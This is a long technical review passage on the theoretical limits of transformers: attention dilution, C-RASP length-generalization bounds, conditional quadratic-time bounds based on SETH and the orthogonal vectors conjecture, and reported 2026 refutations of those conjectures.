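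Sparse attention gives most tokens a weight of exactly zero. One form of it is entmax, a family of functions that subtract a threshold from the scores and set any negative result to zero. In the simplest member of the family, the weight of token i is max(0, sᵢ − τ), with the threshold τ chosen so that the weights add up to one. For scores of 2, 0 and 0, the threshold is 1 and the weights are 1, 0 and 0. Adding a million more tokens with a score of 0 leaves the first token's weight at 1, whereas under softmax it would fall to nearly zero.

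Entmax may discard tokens that matter. As an input grows, chance alone produces a wider range of scores, so a fixed threshold rule tends to select too few tokens on long inputs. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore combined entmax with a scaling that each attention head learns. On a task of recalling paired items, their model reached 95.3% accuracy at 65,000 tokens, about a thousand times its training length of 64. This refutes any claim that attention must fail far beyond its training length, though the task was synthetic and suited to sparse attention. In language modelling, their method improved retrieval at eight times the training length.

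Top-k attention keeps the k highest scores and drops the rest. With k = 64, a token with a margin of 10 keeps a weight of at least 0.997 at any length. *DashAttention* (Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes the drawbacks. The number k stays the same however many tokens the answer depends on. Dropping a token also removes the training signal that would have taught the network to keep it. And ranking individual tokens saves little computation, because the model must first compute every score.

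Designers can save computation by dividing the text into blocks, summarizing each, and searching only the blocks whose summaries look relevant, but a summary may obscure the one token that matters. *DashAttention* uses entmax to choose the blocks, so their number varies with the query and the training signal can still pass through the selection step. With 75% of the attention skipped, its accuracy was comparable to that of full attention, and it ran up to 3.3 times as fast as FlashAttention-3, a heavily optimized implementation of full attention.

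Other designs limit attention to a window of recent tokens or subtract from each attention score a penalty that grows with distance. Both stop distant tokens from drawing attention away from near ones, but distant tokens contribute little or nothing directly, and information from them has to pass through several layers. The dilution theorem therefore applies to a model only if the relevant heads use plain softmax over the whole input, with scores that don't grow with the input's length. Outsiders usually cannot check this for a closed model.

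### Small changes to a long prompt

Dilution concerns a single attention head. *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) proves a related limit for the whole network. The proof applies to decoders with compact positional encodings, in which the numbers representing positions stay within a fixed, bounded region however long the text is. The researchers say this includes most modern language models.

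Their theorem concerns two prompts of equal length that end in the same token. For any tolerance, there is a fraction such that if the prompts differ in less than that fraction of their tokens, the model's predictions differ by less than the tolerance. The fraction depends on the model but not on the length of the prompts. The proof takes more work for decoders than for encoders, because the first positions in a decoder attend to only a few tokens, so changing an early token can have a large effect on the next few positions.

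It follows that no single model can learn to continue both of these sequences: one that is all 0s, and one in which the 1s are separated by ever longer runs of 0s, as in 1010010001. The second has infinitely many 1s, but they become so rare that the share of positions where the sequences differ tends to zero. A model that learns to continue the first must eventually predict 0 every time on the second, so it misses infinitely many 1s. No model can learn every repeating pattern either, because a pattern with a single 1 in each block of k symbols is too close to all 0s once k is large enough.

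The theorem gives no value for k. If a model tolerated changes to one token in a million, it might still learn every pattern with a shorter period. The definition of learning is also strict, since the correct token's score must exceed every other token's by some fixed amount at every length. A model whose margin shrinks toward zero without reaching it would fail this definition, even though it always ranks the correct token first.

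Pasten and colleagues tested several language models on a string of 190 zeros with some symbols replaced at random positions. With one symbol replaced, every model still predicted 0, and with nine replaced, all but two did. This fits the theorem but is weak evidence for it, because 0 is also the sensible guess after a long run of zeros with a few random exceptions. A more informative finding is that scaling the attention scores with the logarithm of the length made predictions markedly more sensitive to such changes. This suggests that the fix for dilution also loosens the theorem's limit, but makes the model easier to disturb with small edits.

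### C-RASP and the guarantee for longer inputs

Length generalization is correct behaviour on inputs longer than any seen in training. Transformers achieve it on some tasks but not on others that look no harder, and theorists have tried to predict which tasks allow it. Their main tool is C-RASP, a small programming language that describes what transformers can compute by counting. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) calls it the standard formalism for studying decoders with softmax attention.

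A C-RASP program is a fixed list of instructions without loops. At each position in a string, it can check which symbol is there and count how many positions so far meet a condition. It can add, subtract and compare these counts, and combine the results with "and", "or" and "not". The program's answer is the result of its last instruction at the last position. Attention heads are suited to counting because they can average evenly over a string.

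Majority takes one line, which checks whether there are more 1s than 0s. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer example, a program that recognizes correctly matched brackets nested at most four deep. At each position, it subtracts the number of closing brackets so far from the number of opening ones. The difference must stay between 0 and 4 and end at 0. For "(())" the differences are 1, 2, 1, 0, so the program accepts the string. For "())(" they are 1, 0, −1, 0, so it rejects the string at the third symbol. The program has two layers because it counts brackets and then checks a condition on those counts at every position.

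Parity has no C-RASP program, because comparing counts is not enough to tell whether a count is even in strings of every length. More surprisingly, there is also no C-RASP program that takes a string of a's, b's and e's and decides whether the last symbol other than e is a b, even though a person can do this by remembering one symbol.

Zhou and colleagues proposed that transformers tend to generalize to longer inputs on exactly the tasks that have a short program in RASP-L, a language related to C-RASP. Nobody had fully defined RASP-L, so it was hard to prove that a task had no such program. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) made the conjecture precise by replacing RASP-L with C-RASP and the limit transformer, a mathematical object that has unlimited context and can use positions only in restricted ways. Its computation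 can depend on a token's place in a repeating cycle, and it can attend to tokens a fixed distance back.

They then described an idealized learner. For each length n, it considers transformers with a context of n tokens and keeps those that give the right output on every input of up to n/2 tokens. From these, it chooses one that is close to the simplest. Their measure of complexity includes the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and how much attention depends on the distance between positions. If a single limit transformer can do the task at all lengths, then once n is large enough, the chosen transformer is correct on every input of up to n tokens.

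The proof works by elimination. Because the correct solution has limited complexity, the learner chooses among only a finite number of underlying algorithms. Every wrong algorithm makes a mistake on some input of finite length, so once the training inputs are long enough to include a mistake by each, only correct algorithms remain. Every C-RASP program has a corresponding limit transformer, so the guarantee covers every task that a C-RASP program can solve.

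Huang and colleagues also proved that the guarantee does not cover some tasks. When a limit transformer processes a string of 2N symbols, its computation on the second half needs only about log N bits of information from the first half. Copying an arbitrary string or adding N-digit numbers requires far more, so no limit transformer can do either task at every length. When the researchers trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150, the models generally succeeded on tasks that had a C-RASP program and failed on those that did not.

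The guarantee assumes conditions that differ greatly from real training. The learner must see all possible inputs up to a given length, and there are about two quadrillion strings of up to 50 binary symbols. It must also fit them perfectly and find a solution close to the simplest one, which gradient descent isn't guaranteed to do. The guarantee also assumes that attention scores are scaled with the logarithm of the length, which removes the dilution that occurs with ordinary softmax. In its basic form, it doesn't show that a network will fail when a task has no limit transformer, and the network might still handle inputs twice as long as those it trained on. A safety argument that cites the absence of a C-RASP program as proof that a model will fail on long inputs is therefore relying on experiments, not on the guarantee.

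### Why no formula gives the sufficient training length

Huang and colleagues left open how long the training inputs have to be. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) makes this question precise. A learner sees the correct answer for every string up to length N and knows that some program of at most a given size produces all the answers. How large must N be for the learner to identify the right behaviour at every length?

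Two programs may agree on all short strings and differ on a longer one, so for every pair of programs of that size that differ, N must be at least the length of the shortest string on which they disagree. Chen, Ma and Li proved that an algorithm can compute a sufficient N exactly when an algorithm can decide whether two programs always give the same answers. If we can compute N, we can compare two programs by running both on every string up to that length. Conversely, if we can tell which programs differ, we can search for the shortest string that separates each differing pair, and the length of the longest of these strings is a sufficient N.

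| What the learner has to identify | Training length that is enough | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Finite automaton with c states | 2c − 2 | Chen, Ma and Li |
| One-layer C-RASP with constants up to T | proportional to T² | Chen, Ma and Li |
| Restricted two-layer C-RASP with K heads | T to a power proportional to K | Chen, Ma and Li |
| Two-layer C-RASP in general | no computable bound | Yang and colleagues |
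| Transformer with fixed precision throughout | exponential in a polynomial of precision, width and depth | Yang and colleagues |

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed memory that reads a string once. The restricted two-layer programs lack constant offsets, such as the 4 in the bracket program. Yang and colleagues proved that these programs cannot recognize brackets of limited nesting depth, although two-layer programs with offsets can.

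Yang and colleagues showed this by turning equations into programs. Matiyasevich had resolved Hilbert's tenth problem by proving that no method can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. Any such equation can be broken down into steps of the form x = 5, x + y = z or x × y = z. The researchers represented the value of each variable by the number of times its letter occurs in a string, which makes addition easy to check by comparing counts.

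The program can verify a multiplication by counting if the letters are arranged suitably. For 3 × 2 = 6, the string is xxx zzzyZZZY zzzyZZZY (spaces added for readability). It contains three x's, two y's and six z's, and the capital letters are only markers. At each y, the program checks that the number of z's minus the number of Z's equals the number of x's. At each Y, it checks that the numbers of z's and Z's are equal. Together with some checks on the order of the letters, this forces every run of z's or Z's to be as long as the run of x's, so the number of z's must be the product of the numbers of x's and y's.

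Yang and colleagues joined such checks to build, for any equation, a two-layer program that accepts a string only if it encodes a solution. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary equation has a solution, so none can decide whether an arbitrary C-RASP program accepts at least one string. Therefore no algorithm can decide whether two programs are equivalent, and so none can compute a sufficient training length. The required length grows faster than any computable function. If an equation has only enormous solutions, its program rejects all shorter strings, just as a program that always answers no would.

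This applies to any learning method, since no learner can tell apart two targets that agree on all its training data. But the theorem is about the hardest programs of a given size, so it doesn't show that majority is hard to learn, and the usual test tasks don't encode unsolved equations. It also covers only transformers with enough precision inside attention to average evenly over any number of tokens, which no fixed number format provides. Finally, it requires correctness on inputs of unlimited length. If a model's maximum context is a million tokens, a sufficient N exists and is at most a million.

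The theorem rules out a safety argument in which a developer uses a general formula to calculate a length from the model's size, tests the model on all inputs up to that length, and concludes that it will behave correctly on inputs of any length. If the model's context is limited, testing every possible input would be enough in principle, but it is still impractical because there are about 10³⁰¹ binary strings of length 1,000 alone.

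If the network also rounds inside attention, it can count only up to a fixed threshold. Yang and colleagues proved that transformers of this type correspond to a fragment of C-RASP without subtraction, and that a computable training length exists for them. They also showed that the bound on this length is exponential and can't be improved in general. For example, suppose the task is to check whether a string contains at least 2^p copies of a letter. The threshold takes about p bits to write in a program, but the answer is no for every string shorter than 2^p. With p = 32, a learner would see a yes only in strings of more than four billion symbols.

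The more realistic assumption about precision makes the general bound computable, but the bound is still too large to use as a target for training or testing a real model. Its exponent is a polynomial in the precision, width and depth of the network. Even if that polynomial were only as large as the width, and the width were 4,096, the bound would be around 10¹²³³ tokens.

### Bounds that depend on the task

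More recently, Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, studied how the necessary training depends on the task for limit transformers with one and two layers. Their proofs use simulation. For any long string, they construct a short one on which two given transformers behave almost as they do on the long one, for example by keeping the proportions of the tokens that receive attention roughly the same. If the two transformers agree on all short strings, they must therefore nearly agree on the long ones.

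For one layer with finite precision, the sufficient training length is the larger of two quantities, up to a constant factor. One is 2^(p/γ), where p is the number of bits and γ is the smallest gap between attention scores. At this length, the logarithmic scaling of scores gives every token below the top score so little weight that it rounds to zero. With 16 bits, this happens at 65,536 tokens for a gap of 1 and at over four billion for a gap of 0.5. The other quantity grows with the sixth power of the vocabulary size, which is 64 for two symbols and more than 10²⁸ for 50,000. The bound is mainly useful for showing qualitatively that small score gaps, large weights and many symbols all call for longer training inputs.

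In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reduced the bounds on how many training strings are necessary from doubly to singly exponential in the size of the program. Their result covers one-layer C-RASP and the fragment that matches fixed precision. They write long repetitions in compressed form, so that a million a's followed by a b takes only a few characters. If two programs differ, some string that separates them has a compressed description of polynomial length. There are at most exponentially many such descriptions, and a learner who sees all the corresponding strings can tell the programs apart. Individual strings may still be exponentially long once written out.

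They applied this to a puzzle about parity. Parity has no C-RASP program, but parity restricted to strings with at most 100 a's has one, which checks whether the number of a's is 0, 2, 4, and so on up to 100. The conjecture therefore predicts that transformers will generalize on the restricted task. Yet on strings of up to 100 symbols, it is the same task as ordinary parity, on which they fail. Zetzsche and colleagues' explanation is that the program's length grows in proportion to the maximum number of a's, and their bound on the necessary sample is exponential in that length. A program that only checks whether there are more than 100 a's is much shorter, because the number 100 takes only a few bits to write, and transformers do generalize on that task.

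This explanation is plausible, and it brings back Zhou and colleagues' original idea that the program should be short. It isn't a proof, as Zetzsche and colleagues acknowledge, because an upper bound on the number of examples needed doesn't show that the network needs that many. But it weakens predictions based only on whether a program exists, since predicting a model's behaviour on long inputs also requires knowing how long the shortest program is.

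*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, October 2026) treats the number and length of training strings together, for fixed-precision transformers with any number of layers. Such a network behaves like a machine that moves through states and can never return to one it has left, because it cannot remove anything from its memory of the text. Henry and colleagues compute a length C at least as long as the longest possible chain of these moves. If two networks agree on all strings of up to C tokens, they agree on all strings.

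Each move in a chain may require one particular symbol. With an alphabet of s symbols, a random string of length C then completes a chain of C moves with probability 1 in s^C. For two symbols and a chain of 20 moves, this is about one in a million, but more than half of random 40-symbol strings complete the same chain. Doubling the length can therefore replace a vast number of extra examples. In experiments on three families of tasks, networks trained on longer strings also needed far fewer of them to perform well at five times the training length.

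Henry and colleagues say that their theory doesn't yet give realistic numerical bounds, because its constants depend on how many values the number format can represent. They also leave out positional encodings, apart from an extension to local attention, and replace gradient descent with an idealized learner. Their reasoning is still useful for testing models. If a failure occurs only after many separate events in the same conversation, a modest number of long tests could reveal it where a million short ones may not.

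## Theorems that rest on unproved conjectures

Plain attention compares every token with every other, so a million tokens require about a trillion comparisons per head, and doubling the input quadruples the work. According to several theorems, no algorithm can do substantially better, which would make very long inputs computationally demanding regardless of engineering. These theorems depend on unproved conjectures, and in October 2026 AI systems refuted the best known of those conjectures.

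### What a conditional theorem proves

A conditional theorem has the form "if conjecture C is true, no method can do task T". The proof is usually a reduction, which shows how to convert any method for T into a method for something that is impossible if C is true. In the bound on composing permutations, for example, C is the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ.

Suppose a theorem shows that an architecture cannot perform a task if an unproved conjecture is true. The impossibility is then at least as probable as the conjecture. If someone refutes the conjecture, the theorem is still correct, but it is no longer evidence about the task, which may be possible or may be impossible for a reason nobody has found.

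The conjecture behind most of the attention bounds concerns satisfiability. A formula has v variables, each true or false, and a list of clauses. Each clause names at most k conditions, of which at least one must hold, and the question is whether some setting of the variables satisfies every clause. Trying all settings takes about 2^v steps, or a trillion for 40 variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog by two theorists, gives the two standard conjectures about how far anyone can improve on this:

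- **The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH)**, from 1999, holds that for k = 3 every algorithm needs at least 2^(cv) steps for some fixed c above zero.
- **The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH)** holds that the possible savings vanish as clauses get longer. For example, there should be some k for which no algorithm takes only 2^(0.99v) steps, and the same for 0.999 and every other number below 1.

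SETH implies ETH, so anyone who refutes ETH refutes both.

### From satisfiability to attention

The reduction has two stages. The first turns a formula into two lists of vectors, and Zhou (2026), in *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT*, illustrates it with the formula

(x₁ or y₁) and (not x₁ or y₂) and (x₂ or not y₁).

We split the variables into the x's and the y's. For each setting of one half, we write a 1 for every clause it leaves unsatisfied and a 0 for the others. If x₁ is false and x₂ is true, the x's satisfy the second and third clauses, which gives 100. If y₁ is true and y₂ is false, the y's satisfy only the first, which gives 011. These vectors are orthogonal, meaning that no position has a 1 in both, so together the two settings satisfy every clause. If both y's are false, their vector is 110, which shares a 1 with 100 in the first position, so neither half satisfies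 the first clause.

A formula with 40 variables gives two lists of about a million vectors each. Comparing all pairs takes about a trillion steps, which is no better than trying every setting of the variables. But an algorithm that could find an orthogonal pair among n vectors in n^1.9 steps would solve satisfiability with v variables in about 2^(0.95v) steps for every clause length, which would contradict SETH. The orthogonal vectors conjecture is that finding such a pair takes nearly n² steps, even if the vectors' length is only proportional to log n.

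The second stage uses an attention head to do the search. *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (Saha, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives a construction for this. In a simplified version, each token holds one vector from each list, and one extra token serves as a reference. The weights make the score between two tokens equal to minus the number of positions where the first token's list-A vector and the second token's list-B vector both have a 1. Orthogonal vectors therefore score 0, and all other pairs score −1 or less. The reference token always scores 0 and contributes the number 2 to the average, while every other token contributes 1.

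Multiplying all the scores by a large enough factor makes softmax give almost no weight to any score below 0. For a million tokens, a factor of 20 is enough, because the irrelevant tokens then share at most about 0.2% of the weight. The head's output for a vector in list A is then close to 2 if the vector has no orthogonal partner, and about 1.5 or less if it has one. Anyone who could compute attention in much less than n² time could therefore use these outputs to tell whether an orthogonal pair exists.

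Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde (2023), in *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention*, proved that attention takes quadratic time unless SETH is false, even if an approximate answer is allowed. In the same year, Alman and Song showed that the difficulty depends on the size of the numbers in the queries and keys. As *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (2026) summarizes their result, a close approximation can be computed in nearly linear time if these numbers stay well below √(log n), and the conditional quadratic bound applies once they reach about that size. This fits the construction above, in which the scores have to grow with log n and each score is built from products of query and key numbers. Attention is hard to approximate when it is sharp enough to pick single tokens out of a long input, and easier when it spreads its weight broadly.

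These results concerned one head, and a large model has thousands. Until March 2026, it remained possible that some method could compute all the heads together in little more time than one head takes. For 10,000 heads and a million tokens, the earlier bounds ruled out only methods that take much less than about 10¹² steps, while computing the heads separately takes about 10¹⁶. Saha and colleagues showed that no such shortcut exists if SETH holds. In their construction, each head's weights encode a different vector from a third list, so that the whole network searches for orthogonal triples. With L layers of H heads and n tokens, this search needs about LHn² steps.

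### The refutation of October 2026

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm, found by one of its models, that solves satisfiability for every fixed clause length in roughly 2^(v log log v / √(log v)) steps. As v grows, the exponent falls below any fixed fraction of v, which refutes both ETH and SETH. Anthropic released an independent refutation soon after. OpenAI's proof came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

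If the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) and its strong form (SETH) turned out to be false, it wouldn't follow that fast attention exists. The reduction turns a fast attention algorithm into a fast satisfiability algorithm, and nobody knows how to do the reverse. In the blog post's words, the failure of ETH and SETH "doesn't mean their implications are false".

Another refutation from the same month shows how a faster algorithm for one problem can overturn conjectures about others. Under the 3SUM hypothesis, deciding whether three of n numbers add up to zero would take nearly n² steps, and under the APSP hypothesis, finding all the shortest routes in a network of n points would take nearly n³. Theorists had reduced both problems to a third, about triangles in sparse networks. Anthropic's Claude found a faster algorithm for a version of the triangle problem, and the reductions turned it into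 faster algorithms for 3SUM, APSP and many other problems. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lists satisfiability and orthogonal vectors as the exceptions that gained nothing. The reductions relevant to attention run from satisfiability to orthogonal vectors to attention, so the October algorithm for satisfiability does not give a faster one for attention. A fast algorithm for attention would have refuted SETH, and would still refute the orthogonal vectors conjecture.

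The refutation also doesn't speed up anything in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. The formula that corresponds to a million tokens has 40 variables. But the quadratic bound had just as little bearing on practice, since it never ruled out a fast method for inputs of up to a million tokens.

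### Where the orthogonal vectors conjecture stands

The attention bounds hold without SETH if the orthogonal vectors conjecture is true, because their proof goes through the orthogonal vectors problem. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* already states the bound of Duman Keles and colleagues this way. Alman and Yu (2025) also rely on the orthogonal vectors conjecture. Saha and colleagues describe Alman and Yu's theorem as showing that no alternative that runs in less than quadratic time can capture all the pairwise relationships between tokens, even approximately. Saha and colleagues' own bound needs a stronger conjecture, about triples of vectors instead of pairs. A fast method for pairs would give a fast method for triples, by trying each vector of the third list in turn, so the conjecture for triples can be true only if the one for pairs is.

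*Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) reports that the conjecture was still open in November 2026, even for pairs. The best algorithm for vectors of length c log n beats n² by a margin that shrinks towards nothing as c grows. But the case for the conjecture has weakened. *New and Improved Concrete Lower Bounds for Orthogonal Vectors* cites SETH as the positive evidence for it, and that evidence is gone. The conjecture lost a second source of support in November, when *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) presented an AI-found algorithm for detecting fully connected groups in networks whose links join three or more points. The hypothesis it refuted had implied that the search for orthogonal vectors is hard when the vectors are fairly long. Some experts had already doubted the conjecture, and Williams suggested a possible way to refute it in *The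 Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture and Non-Uniform Circuit Lower Bounds*.

Researchers have looked for other conjectures to base these results on. Zhou derives the hardness of orthogonal vectors from a hypothesis about formulas whose clauses get longer as variables are added. The October algorithms don't cover such formulas, but researchers have had little time to try to refute the hypothesis. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, return to a conjecture from 1990, which implies that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(v^0.99) steps, or with any other power of v below 1 in the exponent. They show that many results based on ETH still hold under this conjecture, with slightly weaker bounds. However, the conjecture doesn't restore the attention bounds. An algorithm that found orthogonal pairs in n^1.5 steps would solve satisfiability in about 2^(0.75v) steps, which the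 conjecture allows.

Chukhin proved, without relying on any conjecture, that constant-depth circuits without majority gates, the kind that define AC0, need nearly n² gates to find orthogonal pairs when the vectors are somewhat longer than log n. This is real evidence, but only about circuits too weak to compute even parity efficiently.

### Limits that need no conjecture, and conjectures that came true

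The October refutation does not affect Chen, Peng and Wu's theorem on chains of lookups, which rests on no conjecture. Saha and colleagues also proved that computing a transformer whose vectors are at least as long as the input takes about as much arithmetic as LH separate matrix multiplications, provided that multiplying two n × n matrices takes n^ω steps with ω greater than 2. That condition was still unproved in March. In November, according to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), OpenAI proved that circuits which multiply matrices by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing need at least n^2.25 / 2 multiplications or divisions. Together with a matching algorithm from October, this makes ω exactly 2.25, so the condition holds and the bound becomes about LHn^2.25. The bound applies only to methods that use arithmetic, exponentials and logarithms,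 so a program that manipulates individual bits might still do better.

Two famous conjectures have also been proved. The Unique Games Conjecture, on which theorists had based many results about the difficulty of approximation, was among the 372 problems on which OpenAI reported solutions or progress in October. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved Valiant's conjecture that VP differs from VNP, which means that no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a matrix (the determinant's formula without the minus signs). Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Valiant's conjecture is an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P differs from NP. Neither proof settles whether TC0 differs from NC1.

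### How far to discount a conditional theorem

Bill Gasarch's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) includes notes from two years earlier on why theorists believed the 3SUM, APSP, ETH and Unique Games conjectures. They believed the first three mainly because many people had looked for faster algorithms without success. With Unique Games confirmed and the other three refuted, Gasarch counted theorists as right about one of the four.

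That score probably makes such conjectures look worse than they are. Finding one fast algorithm refutes a claim that none exists, but proving the claim requires ruling out every algorithm. Chukhin notes that nobody has even proved that any problem in NP needs circuits whose size grows faster than in proportion to the input. If SETH had been true, it would almost certainly still be open and would not appear in the tally. The AI systems also left most problems unsolved. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) puts OpenAI's success rate in the October release at under 10%.

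Still, the episode shows that decades of failed attempts are weaker evidence than they seem. Fischer observes that all of these refutations used an algebraic algorithm. If most earlier attempts overlooked the same kind of method, their failures were not independent, and a hundred of them may count for little more than a few. Theorems that rest on the same conjecture are not independent either. A safety argument that cites three results based on SETH would have lost the support of all three at once.

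More precise conjectures deserve a larger discount. SETH ruled out even a 1% saving in the exponent, so a small improvement was enough to refute it, while the 1990 conjecture allows such savings and survived. Aaronson's confidence that P differs from NP went from 97% to 95% after ETH was refuted, then back to 96% after the proof about VP and VNP. By this reasoning, confidence that TC0 and NC1 differ should also drop only a little, since that conjecture requires only that two classes be unequal, not any exact running time. A bound that needs a running time of nearly n² is more vulnerable.

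How much to discount a conditional theorem should depend on the weakest conjecture its proof needs and on how much would change if that conjecture failed. For attention, the weakest is the orthogonal vectors conjecture, not SETH. Claude's algorithm for 3SUM takes n^1.9992 steps instead of n². If attention had an algorithm with the same exponent, going from a million tokens to a billion would multiply the work by about 994,000 instead of a million. The conjecture would be false, but the forecast that very long inputs will continue to require a lot of computation would hardly change. Sparse attention that skips most comparisons threatens that forecast far more, and it already did when SETH had not been refuted.

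## A head-to-head test of seven theories

Even a correct theorem that depends on no unproven conjecture can be a poor guide to what trained networks do. In October 2026 Altabaa and colleagues tested seven theories of transformers by working out what each predicts about 19 tasks and comparing the predictions with the results of three experiments. None of the theories fitted all the results, and on language models every one did worse than a rule that ignores the task.

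### The theories and the tasks

Each theory classifies tasks as easy or hard for a transformer that answers in a single pass. Three of them are the circuit classes AC0 and TC0 and the counting language C-RASP. A task is easy under AC0 or TC0 if some circuit family in that class solves it, and easy under C-RASP if some C-RASP program does. The star-free languages are patterns that depend on the order of symbols but not on periodic counts, such as whether a symbol appears an odd number of times. Decoders in which each attention head picks a single position recognize exactly these languages.

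Massively parallel computation (MPC) treats the positions in a text as machines with small memories that exchange messages in rounds. Under MPC, a task is easy if a constant number of rounds is enough, with no limit on what a machine computes between rounds. The bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO) cuts the input in two and measures how much information must pass from the first part to the second to solve the task. Under BAPO, a task is easy if a fixed number of bits and a fixed number of looked-up tokens are enough, wherever the cut falls. Parity is easy by this standard because one bit records whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, while majority is hard because the count of 1s takes more bits as the text grows. No theorem connects BAPO to transformers.

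Those six theories concern expressivity, while the seventh, sensitivity, concerns learnability. It predicts that a task is hard if the average number of single-symbol changes that flip the answer grows in proportion to the input's length. It applies only to yes-or-no functions of random bits, so it covers only nine of the tasks.

In some tasks, the network must determine a property of a whole string of bits, such as whether all are 1, whether most are, or whether the number of 1s is odd. In the index tasks, the input specifies one or more positions, and the network must output or combine the symbols there. The sparse tasks are similar, but the positions are fixed and hidden, so the network must learn them from examples. Other tasks are binary addition, tracking nested brackets, and answering questions about a list of links between points. In one-hop induction, the network finds the previous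 occurrence of the last symbol and outputs the symbol after it. In the string c d b c a b, the previous b is followed by c, so the answer is c. A second hop repeats the search from that c and gives d.

Altabaa and colleagues proved their own predictions where the literature had none. For example, they showed that no C-RASP program can do even one-hop induction at every length.

### How the experiments graded the tasks

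The fixed-length experiment used transformers with four layers and vectors of 256 numbers, trained on inputs of one size and tested on new inputs of that size. The sizes ranged from 8 to 256, and the training sets from 256 to 65,536 examples. The length-generalization experiment used sizes 8 to 32 for training and sizes up to 256 for testing. It covered 27 configurations for each task, combining three network sizes with nine ways of encoding position. Both experiments used five random seeds per setting.

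In the language-model experiment, GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash received a description of each task, three solved examples and a test input of size up to 128. The researchers turned reasoning off, so the models had to answer directly.

A network counted as solving a task at a given size if it scored at least 90% on a scale where guessing earns 0% and perfect answers earn 100%. On parity, where a guess is right half the time, this meant getting at least 95% of answers right. On addition and brackets, every part of the answer had to be correct, and the researchers didn't adjust for guessing. A task counted as easy if at least one network or model solved it at the largest size. In the length-generalization experiment, a single network had to pass at every size up to 256.

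| Basis of prediction | Fixed length (19 tasks) | Longer inputs (16 tasks) | Language models (17 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC0 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC0 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| C-RASP | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| MPC | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| BAPO | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Sensitivity | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| "Hard" for every task | 11 | 10 | 15 |

The number of tasks varies because some do not fit every experiment. Discovering the hidden positions in the sparse tasks, for instance, takes far more than three examples.

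### What the "hard" predictions are worth

The last row of the table, which is not in the paper, is a baseline computed from the outcomes that Altabaa and colleagues list. It shows how often someone would have been right by predicting "hard" every time. C-RASP beats this baseline by five tasks in the fixed-length experiment and by three in the length-generalization experiment. On language models, the baseline beats C-RASP, the best of the theories, by three tasks.

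A theory can do better than the rule of always predicting "hard" only through its "easy" predictions. C-RASP does better than the rule in the fixed-length experiment because networks learned six of the seven tasks it predicts are easy. TC0 predicts that 17 tasks are easy and is wrong about nine of them, so it gets one fewer task right than the rule.

Altabaa and colleagues conclude that "hard" predictions are much more accurate than "easy" ones. This holds for small networks, but the difference is smaller after accounting for chance. Across all seven theories, 34 of 40 "hard" predictions (85%) were right in the fixed-length experiment, compared with 47 of 83 "easy" ones (57%). Because 11 of the 19 tasks turned out to be hard, a random "hard" prediction would have been right 58% of the time and a random "easy" one 42%. The theories therefore beat chance by about 27 percentage points when they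 predicted "hard" and by about 15 when they predicted "easy".

For language models, the raw counts are even more lopsided, with 38 of 40 "hard" predictions right and only 11 of 69 "easy" ones. Most of the difference arises because the models failed 15 of the 17 tasks. "Hard" predictions were right 95% of the time, but 88% of the tasks were hard for the models anyway. Such a prediction therefore adds little to the models' general record as evidence that a language model can't do something.

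The grades are also fragile, because a task counts as easy if even one run succeeds. Parity over a few hidden positions counts as easy in the fixed-length experiment, although no more than one run in 25 succeeded at sizes of 64 and above. Brackets of one type with unlimited nesting count as easy in the length-generalization experiment, although only one seed of one configuration generalized to size 256. If these two results counted as failures, C-RASP's lead over the always-hard rule would shrink from five tasks to three in the fixed-length experiment and from three to one in the length-generalization experiment.

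This way of grading makes sense for a safety argument about whether any network can do something dangerous, but it would be a bad way to decide whether people can rely on a network.

### Right predictions for the wrong reason

Star-free, AC0 and C-RASP all predict that parity is hard, and the small transformers did fail to learn it. But these theories attribute the failure to limited expressivity, which doesn't fit the training results. With inputs of size 8 and 65,536 training examples, training accuracy was only 49.7% to 59.1%, depending on the seed. There are only 256 eight-bit strings, and each appeared about 2,000 times during training. A network with roughly three million weights has ample room to store 256 answers. A theorem about strings of unlimited length can't explain why it didn't, so the obstacle must lie in the training.

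C-RASP's score includes other correct predictions of this kind. It predicts that induction is hard for any number of hops, because its programs can only count and cannot look up a position by its content. But networks learned to do one hop, so they can perform such lookups. They failed at two and three hops, which counts as two correct predictions for C-RASP, but an inability to perform lookups cannot be the cause.

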